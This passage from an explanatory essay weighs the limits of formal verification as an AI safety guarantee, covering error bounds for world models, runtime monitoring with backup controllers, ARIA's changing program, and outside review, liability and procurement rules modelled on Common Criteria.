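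They also disagree about what "guarantee" means. Dickson reads the proponents as promising a failure rate of zero, and Ammann answers that a proven limit on the probability of failure also counts. The 2024 paper gives a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

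(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the error rate ε is one in a million per step, 1,000 steps are safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. If it is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only 37%. The proof is valid in both cases, so the buyer needs measurements to estimate ε.

Ammann's remedy is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if the world stops matching the model. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if there were a real guarantee. That objection is too strong, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and a monitor helps detect when it isn't.

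The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids. Dickson expects formal methods to keep making cars and drones safer, but not to prove that they never crash. It is still unclear how many of the applications between these examples a good enough model could cover.

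Later assessments mostly support Dickson's view of the near term. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how leading AI systems behave. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. In robotics, *When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that a verified program can act unsafely if its sensors misread the situation or an action has an unexpected effect.

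ARIA has changed its plans too. It started its program in 2024 hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should work only through gatekeepers. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement had become less likely, so the program would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals. This brings ARIA closer to what the companies sell, largely because its immediate goal is narrower.

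### What could bring the two closer?

If vendors publish their specifications and proofs, outsiders can rerun the checks and look for missing properties. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a public registry that rechecks Lean proofs and lets experts sign off on the specifications. Published cryptographic standards are a precedent. Banks and chip makers will often refuse to reveal their designs, but they could still publish a list of the properties they have proved. Buyers also need to know that the proof applies to the system they are using. This is easy to check if they can compile the code themselves, but much harder for a chatbot on someone else's servers.

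Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on outside review. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers in such industries must state the assumptions behind their safety calculations, and regulators can challenge them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a 2026 funding call that applies a similar idea to software, with some teams building verified components and others trying to break them. Outside assessors' income shouldn't depend on the vendor's approval. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, and gave high ratings to many bad securities.

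**Liability.** Makers of cars and medical devices can already be liable for defects. If a verification vendor were liable only when a proved property failed, it could reduce its risk by proving less. Making the company that deploys the AI liable for the resulting harm would work better, because that company would then want a specification that covers the harm. Even then, a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

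A government can use procurement rules to require every supplier to prove the same properties, which spreads the cost of writing a good specification over many purchases. The closest precedent is Common Criteria, an international scheme in which approved laboratories evaluate security products against stated requirements. The US government requires certification for many of the products it buys for national security systems. The scheme's highest level requires a formally verified design.

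Common Criteria also shows how a procurement rule can fail. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The certificate was valid, but the requirements didn't cover the attackers that a system connected to the internet would face. A rule for AI would therefore have to specify which threats a proof must cover, and the buyer or a regulator, rather than the vendor, should write that list.
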